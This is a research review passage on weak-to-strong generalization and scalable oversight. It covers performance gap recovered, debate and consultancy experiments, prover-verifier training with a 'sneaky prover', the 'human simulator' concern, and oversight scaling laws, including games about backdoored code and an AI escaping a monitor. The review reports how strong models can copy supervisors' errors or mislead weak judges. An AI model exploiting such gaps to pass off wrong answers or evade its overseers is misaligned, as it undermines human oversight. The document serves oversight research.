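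The result on text has held up well in openly available models. When EleutherAI used the half-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 8B, it found a positive PGR on all 21 datasets where there was a gap to recover. On another four, the supervisor, student and ceiling all scored almost perfectly. One of the four was OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions. A model as small as the supervisor would not normally answer these almost perfectly, so something in the format may have revealed the answers.

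*Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) reports similar PGRs for another pair of open models. When Pythia-1.4B supervised Qwen-7B, the PGR was 0.42 in one version of the training and 0.51 in another.

The confidence loss has not held up as well. It beat plain finetuning on 16 of EleutherAI's 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). EleutherAI notes that its models were much smaller than GPT-4 and that the method had little effect at this scale in the OpenAI results. The experiment therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the jump from 0.25 to nearly 0.8. EleutherAI also used trained students to relabel their own training data and then trained fresh copies on the new labels, but this brought no consistent improvement. EleutherAI suggests that plain finetuning may already elicit nearly everything these models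 know about the tasks.

Researchers still use chess to test generated answers. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes each position by listing the pieces and their squares, whereas Burns and colleagues listed the moves so far, but it still counts only the labelled best move as correct. It tries three ways of sampling moves from each model and reports the best result, which slightly inflates every model's score.

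The trends have been less stable. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) trained models on preference signals from weaker ones. Gains were larger when the two models were closer in size, as on chess, but also when the student was larger, as on text. *EnsemW2S* (2025) tried to improve students by making their supervisors more accurate. Better labels made no difference when the supervisor was the smallest GPT-2 and the student was GPT-2-xl or larger.

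In all these comparisons, the supervisor labels the same kind of material it trained on, so its task may be easier than it would be in practice. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained supervisors on ordinary photographs and had them label corrupted ones. The student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19 types of corruption.

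The most informative replication of the reward-model task is by Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. They used public preference data and open models from two families. In the Llama family, a model with 1 billion parameters supervised one with 8 billion, and in the Qwen family, a model with 1.7 billion supervised one with 8 billion. The table gives the percentage of pairs judged correctly with plain finetuning on three helpfulness datasets, averaged over three runs.

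| Models | Dataset | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | HelpSteer3 | 74.03 | 75.74 | 79.34 | 0.32 |
| Llama | Anthropic Helpful | 69.47 | 72.60 | 72.64 | 0.99 |
| Llama | UltraFeedback | 74.94 | 76.68 | 77.31 | 0.73 |
| Qwen | HelpSteer3 | 75.74 | 72.68 | 79.23 | −0.88 |
| Qwen | Anthropic Helpful | 71.05 | 71.50 | 71.31 | 1.73 |
| Qwen | UltraFeedback | 76.97 | 76.56 | 77.43 | −0.89 |

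The Llama results are far better than the 0.1 that OpenAI found. This may be because Le and colleagues used Llama models already trained as assistants, while Burns and colleagues used models that had only been pretrained. Training as an assistant could make human preferences more salient, much as extra training on the comparison data did. But the datasets and the gaps between models also differ, so we can't tell which difference explains the better results. On HelpSteer3, a Qwen student did three points worse than its supervisor, so performance on reward modelling evidently varies from one experiment to another.

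### How far PGR can be trusted

The Qwen student scored 3.06 points below its supervisor on HelpSteer3 and 0.41 points below it on UltraFeedback. The PGRs are almost equal, at −0.88 and −0.89, because PGR divides the student's loss by the gap between the supervisor and the strong-model ceiling. That gap was less than half a point on UltraFeedback, so a trivial loss looked severe.

Even when the supervisor and the ceiling are two points apart, an error of half a point in the student's score changes the PGR by 0.25, and errors of that size are common. On a test of 5,000 puzzles, the number Burns and colleagues used, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 0.7 points from the choice of puzzles alone. Le and colleagues report a case in which the supervisor scored 87.97%, the ceiling 88.05% and the student 89.20%. Because the gap between supervisor and ceiling is only 0.08 points, the PGR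 is more than 15.

PGR can also rank two improvements in the opposite order from accuracy. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) tested a new method on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. With Llama 3 models, the method raised accuracy from 75.2% to 81.5% and PGR from 0.07 to 1.21. With DeepSeek models, accuracy rose more, from 62.4% to 72.9%, but PGR rose only from 0.51 to 0.90. These figures imply a gap between supervisor and ceiling of about 6 points for Llama and 27 for DeepSeek, which is why the smaller accuracy gain produced a PGR gain about three times as large.

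The measure is meaningless when the supervisor outscores the ceiling model. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), the supervisor, Mistral-7B, scored 89.4% on a dataset of moral judgements, while the ceiling model, Llama3-8B, scored 86.5%. A student that scored 88% would be worse than its supervisor but would still get a PGR of 0.48, because the formula's numerator and denominator would both be negative.

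Some researchers have therefore stopped relying on performance gap recovered (PGR). *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) found that differences in PGR between supervisors offered no meaningful insight and used accuracy for its main results. The simplest remedy is to report the scores of the weak supervisor, the student and the strong ceiling with their margins of error, and to leave out PGR where the gap between supervisor and ceiling is not much larger than those margins.

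Accuracy alone would not show whether the weak supervisor was worth using. It learned its task from correctly labelled examples, and the developers could have trained the strong model on those examples directly. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) compares the two approaches with an outperforming ratio, which divides the error of a strong model trained on the correct examples by the error of the student, counting only error above the unavoidable minimum. If the strong model trained on correct examples has an error of 12% and the student 15%, the ratio is 0.8, and training directly would have worked better however high the PGR. The comparison is most useful to a company that plans to have a small model label its data, since there would be no correct examples to train on for questions that no person can answer.

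Burns and colleagues said in their talk that a PGR above 1 is usually random noise, since the ceiling is meant to be the best the strong model can do. Noise is a less convincing explanation for one of Le and colleagues' results on safety preferences, where the Llama student scored 90.83% and the ceiling 89.28%, a difference about twice the variation between runs. The supervisor's probabilities may have been smoother and easier to learn from than the original labels. Whatever the reason, training on the original labels did not draw out everything the strong model could do.

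On two of the three tasks, the ceiling is at human level. People supplied most of the text labels and all of OpenAI's preference labels, so a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 1 means that the student did as well as a model trained on good human answers. Chess is a partial exception, because engines play better than any person and can supply correct moves that no person would find. But people attempt the lichess puzzles, and the difficulty ratings come from how often they solve them. An experimenter could instead choose positions that defeat the best human players and have an engine mark the answers, which would put the ceiling for chess above human level.

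## Debate and assisted judging on questions with known answers

Experiments on scalable oversight mostly measure the accuracy of a judge, a person or weaker model that answers questions with a stronger model's help. Usually no student model trains on the judge's answers. The questions tend to come from public datasets like those in the weak-to-strong experiments, with two or four possible answers each. Researchers treat a judge's accuracy as evidence that people with similar help could accurately label training data for a more capable system.

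### Exam questions with a chatbot's help

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version of Ajeya Cotra's sandwiching proposal, which had not yet been tested. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and the datasets' answer keys replaced the experts who would normally score the result.

Participants answered four-choice questions from two sets, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU draws on practice exams for school students, undergraduates and professionals, and many of its questions need specialist knowledge. QuALITY asks about short stories of about 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes per question, so they had to rely on the chatbot to find the relevant parts of the story. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

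| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person without help | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| The model alone, at its best | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the model, by weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the model did better than people or the model alone, but the experiment was small, with each score for people coming from four participants and 100 questions. Bowman and colleagues hired five people for each of the two tasks but dropped one from each, because those two scored 84% and 89% without help and the design requires people who know less than the model. The exclusions are reasonable, but they make it harder to see cases where the model's help is useless. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could tell which strategies worked, but someone supervising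 a superhuman system would not get that feedback.

The model's help also made people overconfident. On MMLU, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%. Group votes with the highest possible confidence, 99%, were right only 81% of the time. A developer who kept only the most confident labels would still train on many wrong ones.

Participants said they had cross-examined the model, for example by asking about each option in a fresh conversation. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that on MMLU, people were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the model. They suggest, more simply, that the gains came from people answering the questions they knew and copying the model's answers to the rest.

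This strategy could produce scores close to those in the table. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and guesses the others, scoring about 55, while the model gets 60% right on every kind of question. If the person copies the model on the 60 unfamiliar questions, the pair scores 40 + 36 = 76 without the person evaluating any arguments. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same strategy scores 97, so the person adds only two points. The person adds nothing once the model knows everything the person knows.

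The reanalysis is inconclusive because people may have talked longer about harder questions. It also does not explain the gains on QuALITY, where participants used the chatbot to find quotations and then checked them against the story.

### Debates about a hidden story

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) also used QuALITY, but its judges could not see the story at all. Two copies of a model read the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The debaters could quote from the story, and software marked quotations that matched the text as verified.

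Khan and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge asks it questions. They ran each consultancy twice, once with the consultant assigned the right answer and once with the wrong one. The table gives the percentage of two-option questions that judges answered correctly.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 78 | 88 |
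| Language model | 48 | 54 | 76 |

Debate helped both kinds of judge a great deal, but consultancy is an easy method to beat. A judge would be right exactly half the time by believing every consultant, whereas a real assistant would normally argue for the answer it thought correct.

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive, for instance by generating up to 16 arguments and keeping the one that another model scored as most likely to convince the judge. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. This is encouraging for debate, since training a model to win a judge's approval would also make it more persuasive.

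However, the judges may have gained more from the quotations than from the arguments. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues point out in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) that in Khan and colleagues' data, quotations alone helped judges more than quotations and arguments together. Extra rounds of debate also didn't help, so the debaters' replies to each other may have added little.

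### Access to information in place of ability

Khan and colleagues describe their judges as lacking the story but "otherwise as capable" as the debaters. GPT-4-Turbo, for example, served as both debater and judge. The experiment therefore substitutes a gap in information for a gap in ability. The researchers could close the information gap by giving the judge the story. A model that could read the story answered 92.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 75.6% for one that read only the debate.

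Suppose the judge must decide whether a ship's engineer in the story knew that the engine had been sabotaged. One debater quotes a line in which the engineer hides a severed cable, and the software confirms that the line appears in the story. The judge can now answer, because understanding the line takes only ordinary reading.

Suppose two superhuman systems debate whether a million-line program could ever reveal a user's password. The judge has the whole program and every manual and research paper that bears on it. One debater quotes three lines from different files and argues that a rare sequence of events would make them expose the password. The other quotes a fourth line and argues that it rules the sequence out. The judge can confirm all four quotations in seconds but, even with every relevant document, can't work out who is right.

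A debate could still help this judge by reducing the dispute to something easy to check. If the first debater found an input that made the program print a password, the judge would only have to run the program on that input. But if the program is safe, no single input can prove it, and the judge may be left with an argument too hard to follow.

An advanced system will have read far more than its supervisor, so a gap in information is part of the real problem too. But Khan and colleagues note that access to information is only one way in which future models may be stronger. Kenton and colleagues wanted the gap to come from differences in reasoning and knowledge as well, so they tested debate on nine datasets of three types, with 128 questions from each. They turned every question into a choice between two answers. Gemini Pro 1.5 was the debater, and the judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 and three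 weaker models: Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B.

| Type of task | What a weaker judge lacks | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about an article (three datasets) | The article, and some ability | Better, except for Gemma 7B, which gained nothing |
| Questions without an article, such as mathematics, logic and science (five datasets) | Some ability | Better for GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), no significant difference for Gemini Pro 1.0 (p = 0.1), worse for Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 |
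| Questions with images (one dataset) | Nothing, as the only judge was Gemini Pro 1.5 | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |

Debate beat consultancy on all three types, but it clearly beat the judge's unaided answers only when the debaters could see an article that the judge could not. Even then, judges did best when they read the article themselves. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 provide the fairest test of a gap in ability, since Gemma 7B was probably too weak to benefit and Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging a model of equal ability. Only GPT-3.5 improved significantly, and its p-value of 0.037 is weak evidence because it is one of several comparisons.

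Kenton and colleagues also read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge chose the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge had all the information but made a logical error, and the losing debater had often already pointed out the flaw in the winner's argument.

These results may understate what debate can do, because developers have trained models extensively to answer questions but much less to judge debates. Kenton and colleagues suggest training judges for the task. They also note that the results may instead overstate it, because the debaters had been trained to be honest and so may have been unusually bad at defending wrong answers.

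Kenton and colleagues also looked separately at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. It was right on 88% of the questions with an article, 84% of those without one and 71% of those with images. Judges found it about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right, so training on their verdicts would often reward its mistakes. In a similar version of debate, judges were much better at rejecting the stronger model's wrong answers, although they also rejected somewhat more of its right ones.

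### Time limits and planted bugs

Researchers have also weakened judges by limiting their time or tools. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) described two such experiments from his time at OpenAI.

In one study, researchers had people insert bugs into ChatGPT's answers to coding questions and record them, then trained a model to point out flaws in the code. The model missed far fewer of the inserted bugs than ChatGPT did, but it was tested on the same kind of bug it was trained on.

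The researchers then tested whether the critic made people better judges. Participants judged whether model-written programs were correct, without running the code or writing tests. Those with the critic's help were more accurate on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The participants may have been too few or too inconsistent to show a real benefit. Still, the experiment did not clearly show that the critic's skill at finding planted bugs improved human judgement.

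In the other experiment, researchers trained models to write solutions that are easy to check. An "honest prover" tried to solve grade-school mathematics problems and convince a small verifier model that its solutions were correct. A "sneaky prover" tried to pass off wrong solutions as correct, and the verifier learned to tell the difference. They then had people judge the solutions. The problems were so easy that the researchers had to limit the judges to 45 seconds.

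As training went on, people judged the solutions more accurately and more quickly. When the researchers trained a model only to be correct, people became less accurate at judging its solutions. Leike was surprised that training against a small model helped people at all. This result is some evidence that a small model can stand in for human judges, at least on easy mathematics. The solutions became clearer, but the honest prover solved fewer problems than it could have with ordinary training.

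A time limit has the same weakness as a hidden story, because the experimenters can remove the judge's disadvantage without making the judge more capable. Most adults could check a grade-school solution with a few more minutes, but an argument beyond human understanding might still be impossible to follow after a year. Time limits are more realistic when a system produces too much work to review, as when a company has one afternoon to check a million lines of code that its engineers could understand with enough time.

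### Judges who have seen the model's answer

In an ordinary debate experiment, the judge doesn't know the stronger model's own answer, whereas a company reviewing its model's work usually does. Recchia and colleagues therefore told people which answer the model had given and that the model was usually, but not always, correct.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model had answered three of the four correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants gave their own answers, talked to the model and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's direct answers.

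Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both options before talking to it. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the model had got wrong. That is promising, since a supervisor is most useful when the model is wrong. However, Recchia and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so the finding needs to be repeated.

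The second study gave its 106 participants more time and better resources. Each answered 48 questions and could spend about 20 minutes researching each one online. They saw a written answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

The group with the list scored 73% and the group without it scored 74%, so neither did better than someone who accepted every answer without research. The lists may have been part of the problem, since experts judged only about 40% of the suggested questions likely to help. Ten other people who did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than anyone in the main study.

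After doing their research, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. This happened even among participants who could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A person who confirms one detail in a wrong answer may become more confident in the whole answer. Another possible explanation is that websites were most misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong.

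Recchia and colleagues argue that oversight methods should have to beat a consultant that chooses its own answer. When they wrote, they knew of no published experiment with human judges and a modern frontier model in which any method had done so. Researchers also need to report how well a judge would have done by always agreeing with the model, since a careful reviewer can do worse than that.

### Debate as a source of training rewards

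In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate against this more demanding kind of consultancy, but used models as judges. A strong model wrote its own solution to a problem, and another copy of that model, acting as a critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model read both and labeled the solution correct or incorrect. A developer could use that label as a training reward.

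This design removes several artificial features of earlier debates. The strong model composes an answer instead of defending one of two options, the judge sees the whole problem, and no debater has to argue for an answer it judges false. But every solution still has a known verdict. For 976 programming problems, software ran each program against test cases. For 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from examples and applies it to a new grid, the solution had to match the correct grid exactly. Elasky and colleagues tested only the accuracy of the labels and didn't train a model on them.

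They measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect solutions and averages the two. If 80% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is right 80% of the time but has a macro-F1 of about 0.44, because it catches none of the incorrect solutions. The last column of the table shows debate's macro-F1 minus consultancy's, in points.

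| Task | Strong model | Judge | Strong model solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

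Debate helped in three of the five pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. The gain for the larger Qwen models fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, so the exact size of the gains is uncertain. In the three successful pairings, debate reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved by 7 to 10 percentage points. That reduction is especially useful in training, where approving a wrong solution teaches the model to repeat the error.

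These results are better evidence about a gap in ability than the debates over hidden stories, because Gemini 3 Flash had all the information that Gemini 3.1 Pro had but solved only one puzzle in eight by itself. The critic still made it a considerably better judge.

Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In all five pairings, the strong model was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that advantage was not enough by itself. The judge also had to check what the critic said. Elasky and colleagues reviewed cases in which the judge had reached the right verdict. In the pairings where debate helped, the judge had checked the solution itself in at least 78% of these cases, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one, because it tended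 to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairings. It is also hard to apply to work that nobody can grade, where it would be most useful. Elasky and colleagues recommend checking whether the critic outperforms the judge before relying on debate, but that check requires problems with known answers. A developer would have to assume that the critic's advantage carries over from work that people can grade.

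Argument after the opening statements added almost nothing. In the successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time whether it read the whole debate or only those statements. For labelling solutions of this kind, a single independent critique seems to work as well as a debate and takes less compute.

### How wide a gap a judge can handle

None of these experiments shows what happens as the stronger model pulls further ahead. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate this by having models of different strengths play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two replies. On its scale, a model that leads by 400 points should win about ten of every eleven votes. With a gap of that size, they estimated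 that the overseer would succeed at these rates:

- **Debate, 51.7%.** A judge has to pick the debater who is defending the right answer.
- **Mafia, 13.5%.** Five villagers have to work out which player is secretly trying to eliminate them.
- **Backdoor code, 10.0%.** An inspector has to spot a hidden flaw that another model has inserted in a program.
- **Wargames, 9.4%.** A monitor has to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company, while a third model narrates events and decides who won.

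At this gap, the judge in debate has almost no advantage over guessing, since a coin flip would succeed 50% of the time. A player acting at random would almost never win the other three games, so debate's much higher success rate doesn't show that it is the safest method.

Engels and colleagues calculated these rates from straight lines fitted to the results of the games, rather than observing them directly. They assumed an overseer could cross the gap in stages, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so three stages with an 80% chance each would give a 51% chance overall. The published rates use the best number of stages for each game, and they generally fall as the gap widens.

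The trends are somewhat encouraging for debate. On most of the question sets, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. Recchia and colleagues object that the questions stayed equally difficult, so the better judges may simply have known more of the answers. To rule this out, researchers would have to make the questions harder as the judges improved.

Debate also requires a minimum level of ability from the judge, and Burns and colleagues' GPT-2-level supervisors were far below it. Ansh therefore expected researchers to keep studying the two approaches in somewhat different settings for the time being. Later results fit this view. Kenton and colleagues found that debate didn't help Gemma 7B, and Elasky and colleagues found the same for Qwen3-4B.

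As a result, we can infer little about one method from experiments on the other. Elasky and colleagues had Opus 4.5 judge Opus 4.6, the next version of the same model, and the gap between those two is far smaller than the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4. A weak-to-strong method may work across a vast gap only because the strong model can easily recognise the task from poor labels, while debate may work across a small gap but fail once the judge can no longer follow the arguments. To compare the methods fairly, researchers would need to test both with the same pair of models and the same questions.

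### Why the answers have to be known

All these tasks have checkable answers, unlike the work on which people will most need help. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the code and logic experiments, defends using them. Research proposals and experimental plans are the eventual aim, but researchers who started there could not tell whether the judge's labels were right. A judge might feel better informed after a debate and yet be wrong more often. Recchia and colleagues had to know which answers were wrong to discover that people were growing more confident in them.

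This is a good reason to use known answers, but not a reason to make the tasks easy. An experiment can have an answer key without hiding a story from the judge, setting a 45-second limit or offering only two options. A field where people can check the answers may also be as difficult as one where they can't. Ansh suspects, for example, that cryptography is as difficult as AI safety research.

A real supervisor has to decide when to trust the method, and even a difficult task with an answer key leaves this out. Bowman and colleagues wanted techniques that non-experts could apply correctly on the first attempt, without experts telling them whether they had succeeded. But their participants learned the answer after every question, so the experiment could not test this. Researchers could instead let people practise on one kind of question, then have them decide whether they trust the method on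 another kind before seeing their score.

Leike, who treats oversight as a yes-or-no classification problem, suggests adding a flaw to a model's work when no expert can supply an answer key. Even if nobody can grade the original, the altered version is probably worse, so researchers can test whether a judge prefers the original. Realistic flaws are hard to make, however, and a judge that reliably notices planted bugs may still miss the mistakes a model makes by itself.

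## Whether small models err the way people do

The argument from analogy assumes that a student can copy a small model's mistakes about as easily as a person's. Accuracy alone is not enough to test this assumption, because two supervisors that both get 70% of the labels right may still affect a student very differently, depending on which labels they get wrong.

### Why the pattern of mistakes matters

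Suppose two supervisors each have to pick the better of two replies, and the better reply is also the more confidently worded one in 70% of pairs. The first supervisor judges the content but errs at random on 30% of pairs. The second ignores the content and always picks the more confidently worded reply. Both are right 70% of the time. The table shows how many of each supervisor's labels a student would match by following one of two rules.

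| Rule the student could learn | Labels with random slips | Labels that always favour confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the better reply | 70% | 70% |
| Pick the more confident reply | 58% | 100% |

Training rewards the student for matching the supervisor's labels. If the supervisor's errors are random, the correct rule matches the labels best, so a student with enough examples can learn it and become far more accurate than its supervisor. If the supervisor instead favours confidence, the student learns to do the same, scores 70% and recovers none of the gap. Adding more labels makes that outcome more likely.

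Most real mistakes fall between these extremes. Researchers call errors instance-dependent when some examples are more likely than others to mislead the supervisor. On yes/no questions, a student can still learn the right answers if the supervisor is usually right on every kind of example that the student can tell apart. But if the supervisor gets 60% of tax-law questions wrong, a student that can recognise those questions will match more of the supervisor's labels by getting them wrong too. Extra data doesn't average out systematic errors like these.

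Burns and colleagues compared the effects of systematic and random labelling errors using school science questions. They trained simple classifiers on the internal features that a mid-sized model computed for each question. One classifier, the supervisor, used only some of the features available to another, the student, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's labels exactly. Trained on those labels, the student barely improved on the supervisor. When the researchers instead used labels that were equally accurate but wrong at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. After they added random errors to one supervisor's labels, the student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy, so it had removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

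They also varied the errors on their ordinary text tasks while holding accuracy fixed, for instance by putting all the wrong labels on the longest questions. PGR differed greatly between error patterns. Students learned the long-question errors much faster than a small model's errors. They often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random.

### The human simulator

Human mistakes may be especially easy for an advanced model to copy. This worry comes from theoretical work by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. A model trained on human judgements might become what researchers call a human simulator, which predicts what a person would say instead of giving its own best answer.

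Suppose reviewers label programs as safe or unsafe, but always miss bugs that depend on the exact timing of two events. A model that can detect these bugs could report them, or it could predict the reviewers' verdicts. Both strategies give the same answers on programs the reviewers judge correctly, so those labels favour neither. But the reviewers label programs with timing bugs as safe, and only a model that predicts their verdicts will match those labels.

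Whether training produces a human simulator depends partly on what Burns and colleagues call imitation saliency, which is how readily the model represents its supervisor's mistakes. Language models are trained extensively to predict what people write, and continuing a forum thread about vaccines or tax often requires predicting a popular misconception. They have no comparable training in predicting which film reviews a particular small model will mislabel, so the experiments may make copying look like less of a problem than it will be with human supervisors.

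To test an extreme case, the OpenAI team added a sentence stating the supervisor's verdict to every question, so the student could match the labels perfectly by repeating it. Plain finetuning gave an average PGR of 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original questions. With the confidence loss, which lets a student's answers depart from its supervisor's labels, the average fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, although a few tasks still showed a real gain. No human supervisor would be this easy to copy, but the experiment shows that a student capable of answering correctly can still recover almost none of the performance gap, and that the best remedy for text tasks largely fails when copying is trivial.

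However, a model that can see a human label does not always repeat it. In *Humans Hallucinate Too*, Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave language models a set of labelled examples on subjects such as emotion and morality, then asked them to label one of those same examples again. The models sometimes gave a different label, and these disagreements helped to identify and correct annotation errors. The important difference from the OpenAI students is probably that Chochlakis and colleagues only prompted their models, whereas the students were trained on thousands of examples in which repeating the verdict was the best strategy. On subjective questions, it is also harder to say when a human label is wrong.

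### How far students copied small models

Even without such help, the OpenAI students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. On all three tasks and at all model sizes, Burns and colleagues found that students trained with plain finetuning agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, in many cases by a noticeable margin. If a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and its student agrees with it on 80%, both must make the same mistake on at least 10%.

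The student usually seems to have learned the task before it copied the supervisor's mistakes. When the gap between student and supervisor was wide, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell, in some cases well before it had seen all the training data once. Stopping when accuracy against the correct answers peaked raised the PGR on text by about 0.15 compared with training to the end, three times the gain on reward modelling. Stopping when agreement with held-out weak labels began to fall achieved only about a third of the gain on text.

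Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to fit those mistakes. Burns and colleagues suggest that the errors of smaller pretrained models may be hard for pretrained models to fit, at least with limited finetuning data. Earlier research on training one model to match another found something similar.

This trend is one of the most encouraging in the paper, but also the most likely to reverse with human supervisors. Larger language models are generally better at predicting what people write, so they may also be better at predicting people's errors. If so, models would copy more of their human supervisors' errors as they improve, even though experiments with small models as supervisors would show them copying less.

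The small model's mistakes may not be entirely new to the student, though, because small models also learn from human text and their training labels mostly come from people. A small model and a hurried reviewer might both prefer the longer reply, and a large model could easily learn that preference from either.

### Students trained on people's mistakes

The clearest evidence that models can overcome the real human errors in their training data comes from chess. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained models on lichess.org games played by people rated below a set limit. The models learned to predict the next move, without being told which moves were good. With a limit of 1000 or 1300, they reached a rating of about 1500, well above that of any player they had learned from. With a limit of 1500, the model did not surpass the players it had learned from.

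The gain depended on how the model chose its moves. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, while the rest are spread evenly over six bad moves. A model that imitates these frequencies plays the best move 40% of the time, while one that always picks the most common move plays it every time. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their idealized setting, a model can sometimes beat the best of its experts by favouring the most common choice, but not by reproducing the frequencies. However, if half the players make the same bad move, a model that always picks the most common move will make that mistake every time.

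Voting works only if people make different mistakes. In the positions that Zhang and colleagues could compare, players in the 1500 dataset varied their moves less than players in the weaker datasets, which may explain why the model trained on it did not improve. The benefit of voting came mostly from a small share of positions, where the model avoided serious blunders.

These models had learned nothing except the games, so they had no hidden expertise for the labels to elicit. The experiment shows that a model can average out human mistakes, but not that human labels can draw out knowledge that no person has. Zhang and colleagues say it gives no evidence of solutions that a human expert could not reach. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls averaging out mistakes skill denoising, and distinguishes it from skill selection and skill generalization. Generalization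 is the most relevant to superhuman systems, but the paper's evidence comes from simulated experts.

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, came closer to the weak-to-strong set-up. They used small models as supervisors, then repeated the main comparison with people. To make the people unreliable, they gave them only one or two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers to everyday instructions. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on those answers, then had people compare pairs of answers, with 30 to 60 seconds for each pair.

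The researchers used these comparisons in two ways. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to favour the answers that the supervisor preferred. Their own method, iterative label refinement, uses them to repair the training data. If the supervisor prefers the model's answer to the original, it can replace the original, and the researchers then train a new model on the repaired data. With small models as supervisors, refinement helped and DPO added little or nothing. Refinement also did better than DPO when people were the supervisors.

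The ranking of the two methods therefore carried over from small models to people, but the detailed results did not. The human results looked most like simulations in which the written answers were unreliable but the comparisons came from an answer key. Small models were reasonable stand-ins for hurried people writing answers, but they were much worse than people at comparing answers. Whether a small model resembles a person may depend on the task as well as the model.

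A student model can avoid a mistake that a person makes. In one example, a worker asked to explain "random forest", a machine-learning method, described a forest missing from maps. A model trained on the workers' answers gave the machine-learning meaning, and a participant preferred the model's answer. Overall, people preferred the model's answer with at least moderate confidence for just over 20% of the questions.

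But hurried people, like the time-limited judges in oversight experiments, may not make the same kinds of errors as people facing a task beyond their ability. They probably make more varied mistakes than people who cannot follow a proof, who might all trust the same elegant but invalid step. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest competition mathematics or harder programming tasks as a closer match.

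Labels from people and AI models can also differ in ways that error counts don't show. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared hate-speech classifiers trained on human labels with those trained on language-model labels. The classifiers trained on human labels raised an average of 2.13 false alarms for every case they missed, compared with 2.15 for those trained on one GPT annotator's labels. But the classifiers trained on AI labels were more confident when they were wrong. Between 11% and 30% of their errors had a confidence above 90%, compared with 2% to 14% for those trained on human labels.

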